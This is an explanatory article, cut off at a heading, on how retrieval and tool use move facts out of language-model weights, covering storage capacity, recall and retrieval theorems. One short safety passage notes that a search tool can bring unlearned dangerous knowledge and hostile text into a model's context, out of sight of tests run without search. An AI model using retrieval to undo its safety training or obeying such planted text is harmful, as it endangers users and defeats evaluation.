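# How Tool Use and Retrieval Change What a Language Model Must Store in Its Parameters

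## How a language model draws on its weights and on outside tools

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what comes next, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets their values, which then stay the same for every user and every conversation. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state or use from its weights alone, without help from the prompt.

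The model also has a context, the text it can read while answering. This includes the user's question, any instructions from the developer, the conversation so far, and any pasted documents. Other information sits in external stores, such as the web, a hospital's records or a folder of contracts. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, makes a similar division into parametric, working and external memory. An external store can affect an answer only once something copies part of it into the context. Retrieval means finding passages or records and placing them in the context, and the collection searched is called the datastore.

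Much of the information in a model's weights is also stored in some database, so a developer can choose where to keep it. That choice affects how large the model has to be, how often it is wrong, and how well its safety training works.

### How training fills the weights

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. *PretrainRL* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise, the loss, as

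$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the body of text, $x_i$ for the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before it. The true token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

A language model stores facts in its weights because it cannot predict some tokens well without them, even though its training objective does not refer to facts. In the sentence "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai," a reader who knows English can expect a place name after "native of", but needs information about Zhu to predict "Shanghai". Zhu is a fictional person from *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented a population of people, gave each one a birthplace,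 a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained small models on template biographies of them. No attribute could be inferred from any other, so a model could lower its loss on the word "Shanghai" only by storing the fact. The researchers then tested each model on wordings it had not seen for that person, to distinguish knowing the fact from remembering the sentence.

Their models learned in three phases. First they picked up general statistics, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Then the loss stalled at the level that an ideal model with no information about individuals would reach. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The models learned who came from where only after the plateau. A model still on it would answer a birthplace question fluently, with a plausible city that was usually wrong. The models had about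 44 million parameters and were trained on artificial biographies, so the timings may not carry over to commercial systems. However, earlier work had found that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large ones do.

Post-training, the later stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Like pretraining, it changes the model's weights. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, briefly describes both stages. Anthropic pretrained the model on public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It then used post-training to aim for an assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants the model to have.

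### One question, answered from the weights and by search

A user might ask a model without tools where a little-known person was born. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, when it is asked a similar question about which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about anyone of that name. When run as a bare text predictor, it completed a sentence about his sport with "Pickleball". In the usual chat format, it apologised and declined to answer.

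The difference came from a group of internal features (patterns of activity that match a recognisable concept) which the researchers labelled "can't answer". These features seem to be active by default in the chat format. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress them, so the model answers. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named sports more or less at random, including chess.

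Recognising a name does not reliably mean that the model has the fact, though. The researchers also asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The name seems to have been familiar enough to weaken the refusal, and the model then made a reasonable guess. So when a model answers a birthplace question from its weights, they have to store the birthplace and also enable the model to understand the question, detect whether the person is familiar, and decline when the birthplace is missing. How far this circuit explains other models is uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they had to steer the features strongly to get interesting effects.

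Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool* gives a complete example of a model using search to answer a question about the mathematician Claude Shannon. The steps would be the same for someone less well known. The model first writes that it will search for when Shannon was born. It then writes a tool call, which is a request in a set format containing the tool's name and the query "claude shannon birth date". The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Surrounding software picks up the request, runs the search and adds the result, here a Wikipedia page, to the context. The model continues writing from this longer context and answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, with a citation to the page.

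| Step | What happens | What the weights supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing to search | The model starts a tool call instead of an answer | A sense of what it can answer unaided, and the habit of using tools |
| Writing the query | The model names the person and the missing detail | Understanding of the question, the format of the call, some idea of what a search engine needs |
| Running the search | Outside software fetches results | Nothing |
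| Reading | The results enter the context | Reading skill, and enough judgement to notice a page about a different person of the same name |
| Answering | The model states the birthplace and cites the page | Phrasing, and rules such as when to admit doubt or withhold personal details |

The birthplace has moved out of the weights, and nearly everything else has stayed. A pair of formulas in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, a model working alone gives

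$$P_{\text{parametric}}(a \mid q) = P_\theta(a \mid q)$$

and a model with a datastore $\mathcal{D}$ gives

$$P_{\text{RAG}}(a \mid q, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} P_\theta(a \mid q, d)\, P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q, \mathcal{D})$$

where $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance that the search returns document $d$. ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation, the standard name for this arrangement.) The weights $\theta$ appear in both lines. Suppose the search finds the right person's page 80% of the time, the model reads the birthplace off that page correctly 95% of the time, and any other page is useless. The system is then right 76% of the time, and a better search engine alone can never take it past 95%.

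Researchers test the two ways of answering separately. A closed-book test gives the model only a question, while an open-book test also puts a source in the context. The same questions can be used for both. For example, TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, is usually closed-book but becomes open-book when the tester adds the relevant Wikipedia page. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is designed as a closed-book test for models with search switched off.

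### Facts, skills, tool habits and rules of conduct

A model's weights may hold at least four kinds of thing that matter here: facts, such as a birthplace; skills, such as reading a paragraph or following an argument; tool-use habits, which include both the tendency to make a call and fluency in its format; and rules of conduct, such as refusing to help with a weapon.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that language models store facts and skills partly separately. The researchers took OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and split some of its weight matrices into components by curvature, roughly how much the loss rises when a component is disturbed. Averaged over a lot of text, curvature is high for components that many different inputs share and low for those that only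 a few inputs need. The researchers deleted the low-curvature components in three layers and retested the model. Logical reasoning kept 95–106% of its original score, and open-book question answering kept 93–99%. Closed-book question answering fell to 74–86%, and recitation of memorised passages fell to 3–16%.

Recall of rare facts suffered most. Accuracy on which person runs which company dropped by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points. The edit also hurt arithmetic, which did worse than factual recall, at 66–74%, so it did not cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning. In one word problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The researchers leave open whether the model had memorised its sums or needs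 specialised, easily disrupted mechanisms to do them. In either case, arithmetic looks like reasoning but seems to rely on the same sort of components as recalling trivia.

The evidence for tool habits is a remark by one developer, Anthropic. The company publishes its own formats for a few common tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. It says Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, but it gives no figures. If the remark is right, a model's skill with a tool comes partly from familiarity with that particular tool.

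A model's rules of conduct depend on facts it knows. Claude 3.5 Haiku would write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but refused to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. A model that didn't know this would have no reason to refuse. When Lindsey and colleagues looked at refusals more broadly, they found features for particular dangers that mostly respond to ordinary pretraining-style text. These feed into general "harmful request" features that respond to chat. They hypothesize that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to produce refusals.

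All of this is stored in the same weights, so it is difficult to change one part alone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of systems that move such content outside the model, argues that weights tie "knowledge, procedure, and policy too tightly to a static artifact". It adds that the same weights must serve millions of users with different histories and preferences.

### Four reasons to go outside

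The plainest reason to look something up is that the fact is rare. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) put 14,000 questions about people, places and works to ten models, and used Wikipedia page views as a measure of how well known each subject was. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a version of GPT-3, then among the strongest models available, got 19% right. A far smaller model with a search system attached beat it on those questions. Those models are long out of date, but the difficulty with rare facts has a cause that does not go away with age. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not stored it can only guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's own birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also argue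 that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. (How many facts a model can store at all is a separate matter.)

A fact stored in a model's weights may have changed since training. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its weights hold nothing about later events. Anthropic says Claude searches for prices, scores, news and details of people or companies that might have changed, and answers questions about established facts and basic science directly.

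Private facts were never in the training text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives internal documents and proprietary code as examples. Private facts may be the most common case in practice, because according to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves tools that developers wrote for their own applications.

The last reason is that the answer has to be computed. Nobody has written down the total number of sheep in an invented word problem, so a search won't find it, but one line of code gives the answer, 260. The tool does a calculation that the model would otherwise have to do itself.

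A larger model trained on more text might well store more rare facts, but it still wouldn't contain a price that changed this morning or a contract in a private folder.

### A fixed search step and a model that searches

Retrieval can happen without a tool call. In the older design, software searches the datastore with the user's question, pastes the top passages into the context, and only then starts the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) calls this "retrieve-then-read" and notes its weaknesses: it usually searches only once, it cannot refine the query, and irrelevant passages can mislead it. Because the model does not control the search, it cannot look again if the user asks about a botanist and the search returns a page about a footballer of the same name.

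A search agent is a model that issues several searches in turn, reads the results and decides when to answer. According to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), the difference is that the agent controls when to retrieve, what to retrieve and how. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the loop. In turn $i$, the model writes a reasoning trace $t_i$ about what is still missing, then a query $q_i$. The search system returns a set of passages $D_i$, which are added to the context for turn $i+1$. The loop ends when the model judges that it has enough information. If a search returned the footballer, the agent could add "botanist" to its next query. Anthropic says a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while research that compares several things can take ten or more.

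A model that searches as an agent needs more skills in its weights than one with a fixed search step, which needs to do little more than read well. Even if its facts are stored elsewhere, the agent must also notice what it doesn't know, write a query, question bad results and decide when to stop. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early survey, had already listed much of this as the model's job. It says the model has to understand the request, break it into parts, choose a suitable tool for each part and revise its plan along the way.

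### What can leave, what tools replace, and what follows for safety

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise, and proved that a model which looks facts up has no such limit. Their result is about factual recall, whereas the tasks in the table above are mostly of other kinds.

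Another question is whether tools replace reasoning or only give it better material. A calculator does the addition in the sheep problem, but the model still has to work out that the three flocks should be added.

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by changing its weights, and they may also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights. A model with a search tool can bring that knowledge back into its context, along with text by strangers who may want it to misbehave. Tests run without the search tool would not detect either problem.

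## How many facts a model's parameters can store, and how many it can recall

### Counting facts in bits

A model has a fixed number of parameters, each of limited precision, so it can hold only a limited amount of information. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much of that can be facts by inventing facts whose information content they could calculate exactly. Each fact had a name, an attribute and a randomly drawn value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, October 2, 1996). A value picked from $D$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 D$ bits, so a birth city from a list of 200 carries about 7.6. One person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer together carry 47.6 bits. Recording which names are in use adds about 4 bits per person for ten million people out of 160 million possible names. The total for ten million people is roughly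 516 million bits. This is the data set's bit complexity, the smallest number of bits needed to encode it.

They trained small models from scratch on English biographies of these people and estimated how many of the bits each model had learned. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the ratio of bits to parameters is

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

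where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible sets of attributes, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average losses per person on the name and on the attributes. If the model has learned every attribute, $p_2$ is zero and each person counts for the full $\log_2 S_0 = 47.6$ bits. If it guesses evenly among all the options, $e^{p_2}$ equals $S_0$ and the attributes count for nothing. Only the tokens that carry a fact enter the sum, so a model earns no credit for predicting the words "was born on".

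The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. This ratio hardly varied between models of 1 million and 500 million parameters, deep or shallow, and never exceeded 2.3. But to reach 2 bits, each fact had to appear 1,000 times in training, mostly in different wordings. With 100 appearances, the ratio was about 1. A single pass over the web may well include the capital of the United States a million times, but the founding year of a village museum will appear far less often.

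Two other conditions lowered the ratio. Allen-Zhu and Li trained with 16-bit numbers. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits did not lower the ratio, but rounding them to 4 bits (int4), which makes a model cheaper to run, cut it to 0.7. Junk text had a far larger effect. When seven-eighths of the training tokens described 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20 at 100 exposures and about threefold at 300. Repetitive junk about the same thousand people did not reduce capacity. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web page might start with "wikipedia.org", reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

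*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that an institution's founding year takes 9 bits to store, since a plausible year lies between 1500 and 2025, a range of about 500 options. Ten million founding years would then take 90 million bits, not counting the institutions' names.

| Training condition | Bits per parameter | Parameters for ten million founding years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 45 million |
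| 100 exposures | 1 | 90 million |
| 1,000 exposures, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | about 129 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths of the text junk | about 0.05 | about 1.8 billion |

The last row is the 100-exposure figure divided by 20. It is probably closer than the first row to the case of an obscure museum in a real web crawl.

By the 2-bit rule, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. According to Li, however, Lu and colleagues (2024) estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

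### Why another measurement gives 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure using a different kind of data. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. A trained model gives a higher probability to sequences it has seen, so a standard compression method can encode them in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised. As the researchers added sequences, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add storage capacity.

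The two figures measure different things. A random sequence has no meaning or pattern to learn, so every bit stored is pure memorisation, and it counts without the model having to connect a value to a name or handle a new wording. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also have to learn the sentences around them. Their figure of 2 bits is therefore the better guide to how many usable facts fit into a model, though it is a best case.

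Either figure is tiny next to the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, around 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text. In their experiments on ordinary web text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they stored less about each passage and began to learn patterns that carried over to new text.

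In the earlier *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how much training text a model reproduces word for word. The amount grew log-linearly with the size of the model, the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and the length of the prompt, which means that each doubling of one of these added about the same amount. Morris and colleagues object that a model can produce a passage without having memorised it, just as it can answer a sum it has never seen. When they removed duplicates and made the data set large enough, their models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Repetition seems to matter a great deal in both papers, as it did for the invented biographies.

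### Where the facts sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers process each token's position separately. The usual account, which Li traces to Geva and colleagues (2021), is that feed-forward layers store keys and values. On this account, when a pattern in the input, such as a city's name, matches a key, the layer adds the associated information to the model's computation. Dai and colleagues (2022) attributed particular facts to specific "knowledge neurons", and Meng and colleagues (2022) located facts and edited them.

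Results from Allen-Zhu and Li complicate this account. When they removed all the feed-forward layers, the models still stored about 2 bits per remaining parameter after 1,000 exposures. After 100 exposures, these models did worse by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can therefore store facts too, though they seem to need more repetition. Knowledge is also not divided neatly among layers, since removing the last layer of a model close to full capacity could destroy much more than that layer's fraction of the knowledge.

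A model can also store facts without using every parameter for every answer. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide some layers into sub-networks and run only a few of them on each token. Allen-Zhu and Li built one with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. It stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary model. A developer can therefore add room for facts without much more computation per answer, although the extra parameters still take up memory.

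### Skills get smaller, facts do not

If storing facts takes up parameters, the number of obscure facts a model can state should roughly indicate its size. Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, 200 per tier. Many are about founding years, or about the field and one piece of work of a little-known computer scientist. The tiers are based on six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question goes into tier 3 if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not, and into tier 7 if all six fail.

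After discarding 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li compared the scores of 93 open models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The scores fall close to the line

$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + \beta$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $\beta$ is a constant. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.91$), and a model ten times as large scores about 16 percentage points higher. Kandpal and colleagues had already reported a line of this kind for rare facts in 2023, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 inside one family of models, BLOOM. Storage itself grows in proportion to size. The score grows only with the logarithm because the web mentions some facts constantly and a vast number hardly ever, so each further step into obscurity means storing many times more of them.

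Part of the slope comes from how Li built the test. The five open reference models range from half a billion to a trillion parameters, and each step up in size gains one tier, worth a seventh of the marks. That alone gives a slope of about 17 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Dozens of models from other companies also landed near the same line, which the design did not guarantee.

Newer models recall little or no more of this kind of fact than older models of the same size, although small models have improved very quickly on tests of skill. The Densing Law claims that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. If that held for facts, a model of a given size should have gained about 1.3 points a month on Li's questions. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a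 month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that relies heavily on reasoning. Li's explanation is that better training can pack a skill into fewer parameters because a skill is a procedure that applies to many cases, but no procedure yields the year a particular club was founded. If so, moving obscure facts out of the weights would remove the part of what a model must store that better training has not reduced.

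Li also used the line in reverse, to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret, but this use has held up much less well than the flat trend. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found two serious problems. The scoring penalised wrong answers but then raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This inflated the scores of small models, which often give wrong answers instead of declining to answer. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, a figure they did not trust either. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without any review, and that the method could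 not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised paper drops the penalty and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This estimate is not a reliable guide to the model's size. However, Sturb and LawrenceC found no time trend in any of their checks, including those with separate baselines for each company and each model family.

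Li's data also give some idea of which facts models store in their weights. Fame helps less than one might expect. For the most prominent institutions and places in the test, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. For the most obscure ones, the gap between names and years was 4 points. A famous bridge turns up in thousands of texts, but few of them mention when it opened. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and much worse on those of towns. Li infers that recall depends on how often training text states the particular fact, though nobody outside the companies that train the models can count this directly.

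The test cannot distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that stores it but refuses to answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and refused 15% of the tier-5 questions. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1% and refused 85% of them, but it may well have the same facts in its weights.

### Facts that are stored but out of reach

A model may be unable to produce a fact that its weights contain, even when it does not decline to answer. Allen-Zhu and Li cite an extreme case from their earlier work. When each invented person had a single biography in one fixed wording, models trained on the biographies could recite them but could answer almost no questions about them.

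In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in thirteen real models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions on each. To test encoding (whether the fact is in the weights at all), they gave the model the article's text up to where the fact appears and had it either continue the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked plain questions without the article, in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. Models answered each question eight times. A fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either encoding task, and as known only if the model passed all four recall questions.

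GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models of 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking (writing out intermediate text before the answer). Increasing model size helped mainly with encoding. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share that were encoded but could not be recalled tended to grow.

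Rarity reduced recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the article's order, but 74% when the question reversed that order. When given a list of possible answers, models did no worse on the reversed questions, so they had stored the link in both directions but could not always recall it.

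The gap between stored and recalled facts depends somewhat on the definitions. One success out of two is a much easier standard to meet than four out of four. A paragraph of the original article can also supply clues that a bare question lacks, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from context. A user who asks questions only in the natural direction would see fewer failures than 25–33% suggests. The difference between popular and rare facts is harder to attribute to these choices, since both groups faced the same tests.

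Models trained to think before answering used thinking to recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Even with thinking on, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

### How thinking helps with a one-step question

Reasoning helps models recall facts, which is surprising because a fact such as where Oasis first played cannot be deduced. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Reasoning raised pass@k throughout, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so the improvement probably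 did not come mainly from breaking problems into parts.

Researchers found two ways that reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. The first is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of processing per token, so writing more tokens gives it more processing before it answers. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode can't explain the whole gain. In one case, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but with enough filler it gave the correct year, 2018.

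On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. No amount of filler matched real reasoning over the full range of attempts.

The rest of the benefit came from the content of the model's reasoning, through a mechanism that Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from the reasoning, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with its reasoning switched off. The model still named Birendra, whereas with filler of the same length it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts clearly beat filler of equal length. In effect, the model does a small retrieval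 from its own weights, adding related facts to its context that make the next fact easier to recall.

Unlike a search engine, a model may invent the passages it retrieves. Gekhman and colleagues gave the same model web search and had it check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all of those facts were true and 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of that difference, but a smaller gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only reasoning with correct facts would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, checking the facts this way requires a search tool, which one could also use to search for the answer.

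### Full on Wikipedia, far from full elsewhere

Calderon and colleagues write that encoding is close to saturated in the best models, while Li finds that factual capacity still grows with size, but they sampled different facts. WikiProfile draws on an encyclopedia that developers are likely to favour in training. A trillion-parameter model storing 2 bits per parameter would have over a hundred times the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is needed for Wikipedia and textbooks, so one would expect it to do well on WikiProfile. Li deliberately included questions that the reference models fail, and the best models answer 22–28% of tier 7 correctly, some by luck.

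Storage capacity is not the only limit on which facts a model stores, even for facts from Wikipedia. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest Gemma 3 model could hold 54 billion bits, nearly four times the same estimate, yet it had not encoded 23% of the WikiProfile facts. The most likely reason is that, as with the invented biographies, the model saw these facts too few times among too much other text.

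In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models with between 8 and 120 billion parameters about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English. Each model answered every question eight times, and a fact counted as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the tenth of facts with the most page views, the share was at least 58% for every model.

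Thinking helped the models recall few of these facts. In one 12-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of firmly known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. This fits the earlier finding that thinking mostly recovers what a model has already encoded. The result doesn't prove that the remaining facts are absent, because Aijaz and colleagues, unlike Calderon and colleagues, never gave the models the surrounding article text. They acknowledge that some failures may involve facts that the models hold but cannot extract. However, 91–98% of the unknown facts never appeared in any of the eight answers, so whether they are absent or just inaccessible makes little difference to a user.

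Within the Gemma 4 family, going from 12 to 31 billion parameters nearly doubled the share of Arabic questions the model could answer reliably, but only to 12.9%, and it still could not answer 83%. Switching to another company's model would also help little. When one model could not answer a question, a model from another family also failed with a probability of 76% to 99%, depending on the pair. A datastore containing the same Arabic articles would contain all of the facts without using any model parameters.

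## How far retrieval can replace parameters

Researchers began attaching large datastores to language models around 2020, and some early results suggested that a datastore could replace most of a model's parameters. kNN-LM (Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) saved a trained model's internal state at every position in a body of text, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it looked up the most similar saved states and mixed their next tokens into the model's prediction. REALM (Guu and colleagues, 2020) trained the search component together with the language model, so the search got better at fetching passages that helped fill in hidden words.

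Two papers from 2022 reported large reductions in parameters from retrieval. RETRO (Borgeaud and colleagues) built lookup into the network and drew on a datastore of about 1.7 trillion tokens. It roughly matched GPT-3 at predicting a broad collection of text, with 25 times fewer parameters. Atlas (Izacard and colleagues) had 11 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on only 64 example questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. It beat a model about 50 times its size by three percentage points.

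RETRO's figure is for predicting text, not answering questions. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* that RETRO's designers used the trillion-token datastore only for next-token prediction and switched to a small Wikipedia datastore for other tasks. In Shao and colleagues' own system, removing passages that shared short runs of words with the test text made retrieval much less helpful for prediction but hardly changed scores on Natural Questions. Some of a parameter saving measured on next-token prediction may therefore come from copying near-duplicates.

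### Two theorems about recall

Houliston and colleagues proved two theorems about how large a model has to be to recall a given number of facts. Like Allen-Zhu and Li's, their facts consist of a name, an attribute and a value, for example (Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany). A data set gives one value for every pair of name and attribute, and the model must return all of these values correctly.

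The first theorem covers models that answer from their weights. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each must satisfy

$$P \ge \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \log_2 |V_a|$$

where $|\mathcal{N}|$ is the number of names, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes, and $|V_a|$ is the number of values that attribute $a$ can take. The proof is a counting argument. Two people and seven possible birthplaces make 49 possible data sets. A model with five bits of parameters has only 32 possible settings, so for at least 17 of those data sets no setting gives the right answers. Six bits allow 64 settings, which could be enough. Each further person multiplies the number of data sets by seven and adds $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits.

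In the researchers' data, each person has a birthplace (7 options), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which together take 31.2 bits to store. Storing these facts for 10,000 people takes 312,000 bits. That would take 19,500 parameters if a model could use all 16 bits of each one, or 156,000 at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

This argument does not depend on the model's architecture or training, so a better design cannot get around it. However, it assumes that the facts are independent. When Houliston and colleagues made members of a family more likely to share a birthplace, an address and an occupation, smaller models reached the same recall, because facts that can be predicted from other facts take less capacity to store.

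Researchers can build weights that come close to this kind of minimum. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) describes feed-forward layers that the Stanford group constructed directly to hold a given list of $F$ facts. The number of parameters grows as $F \log F$, which matches the theoretical lower bound. The group can also update the facts by swapping in a whole new block, which gives the model one advantage of a database, but the block still has to grow with the list.

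The second theorem covers a model that can query a database. Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer with at most eight layers can recall every fact in any such data set, using a number of parameters that grows at most with the square of the number of attributes. The number of people does not enter into it. To show this, they designed a network that handles the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?" in four steps:

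1. It recognises from the words "Where was" that the question is about a birthplace.
2. It writes the fixed opening of a birthplace query.
3. It copies the name from the question into the query, token by token.
4. When the database returns "Germany", it copies that into a sentence.

The network doesn't need to store any information about Thierry de Sienne, so it works equally well for a billion other people. It does need some parameters for each kind of question, so the number of attributes matters.

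The proof assumes a database that is complete and correct and that answers every well-formed query with the value requested. It also assumes that no two people share a name, that the opening words of a question identify the attribute, and that questions do not exceed a fixed length. Houliston and colleagues say they could relax some of the conditions on wording with a longer proof. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them. The database also still has to store the same 31.2 bits per person.

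### When small models start to use the database

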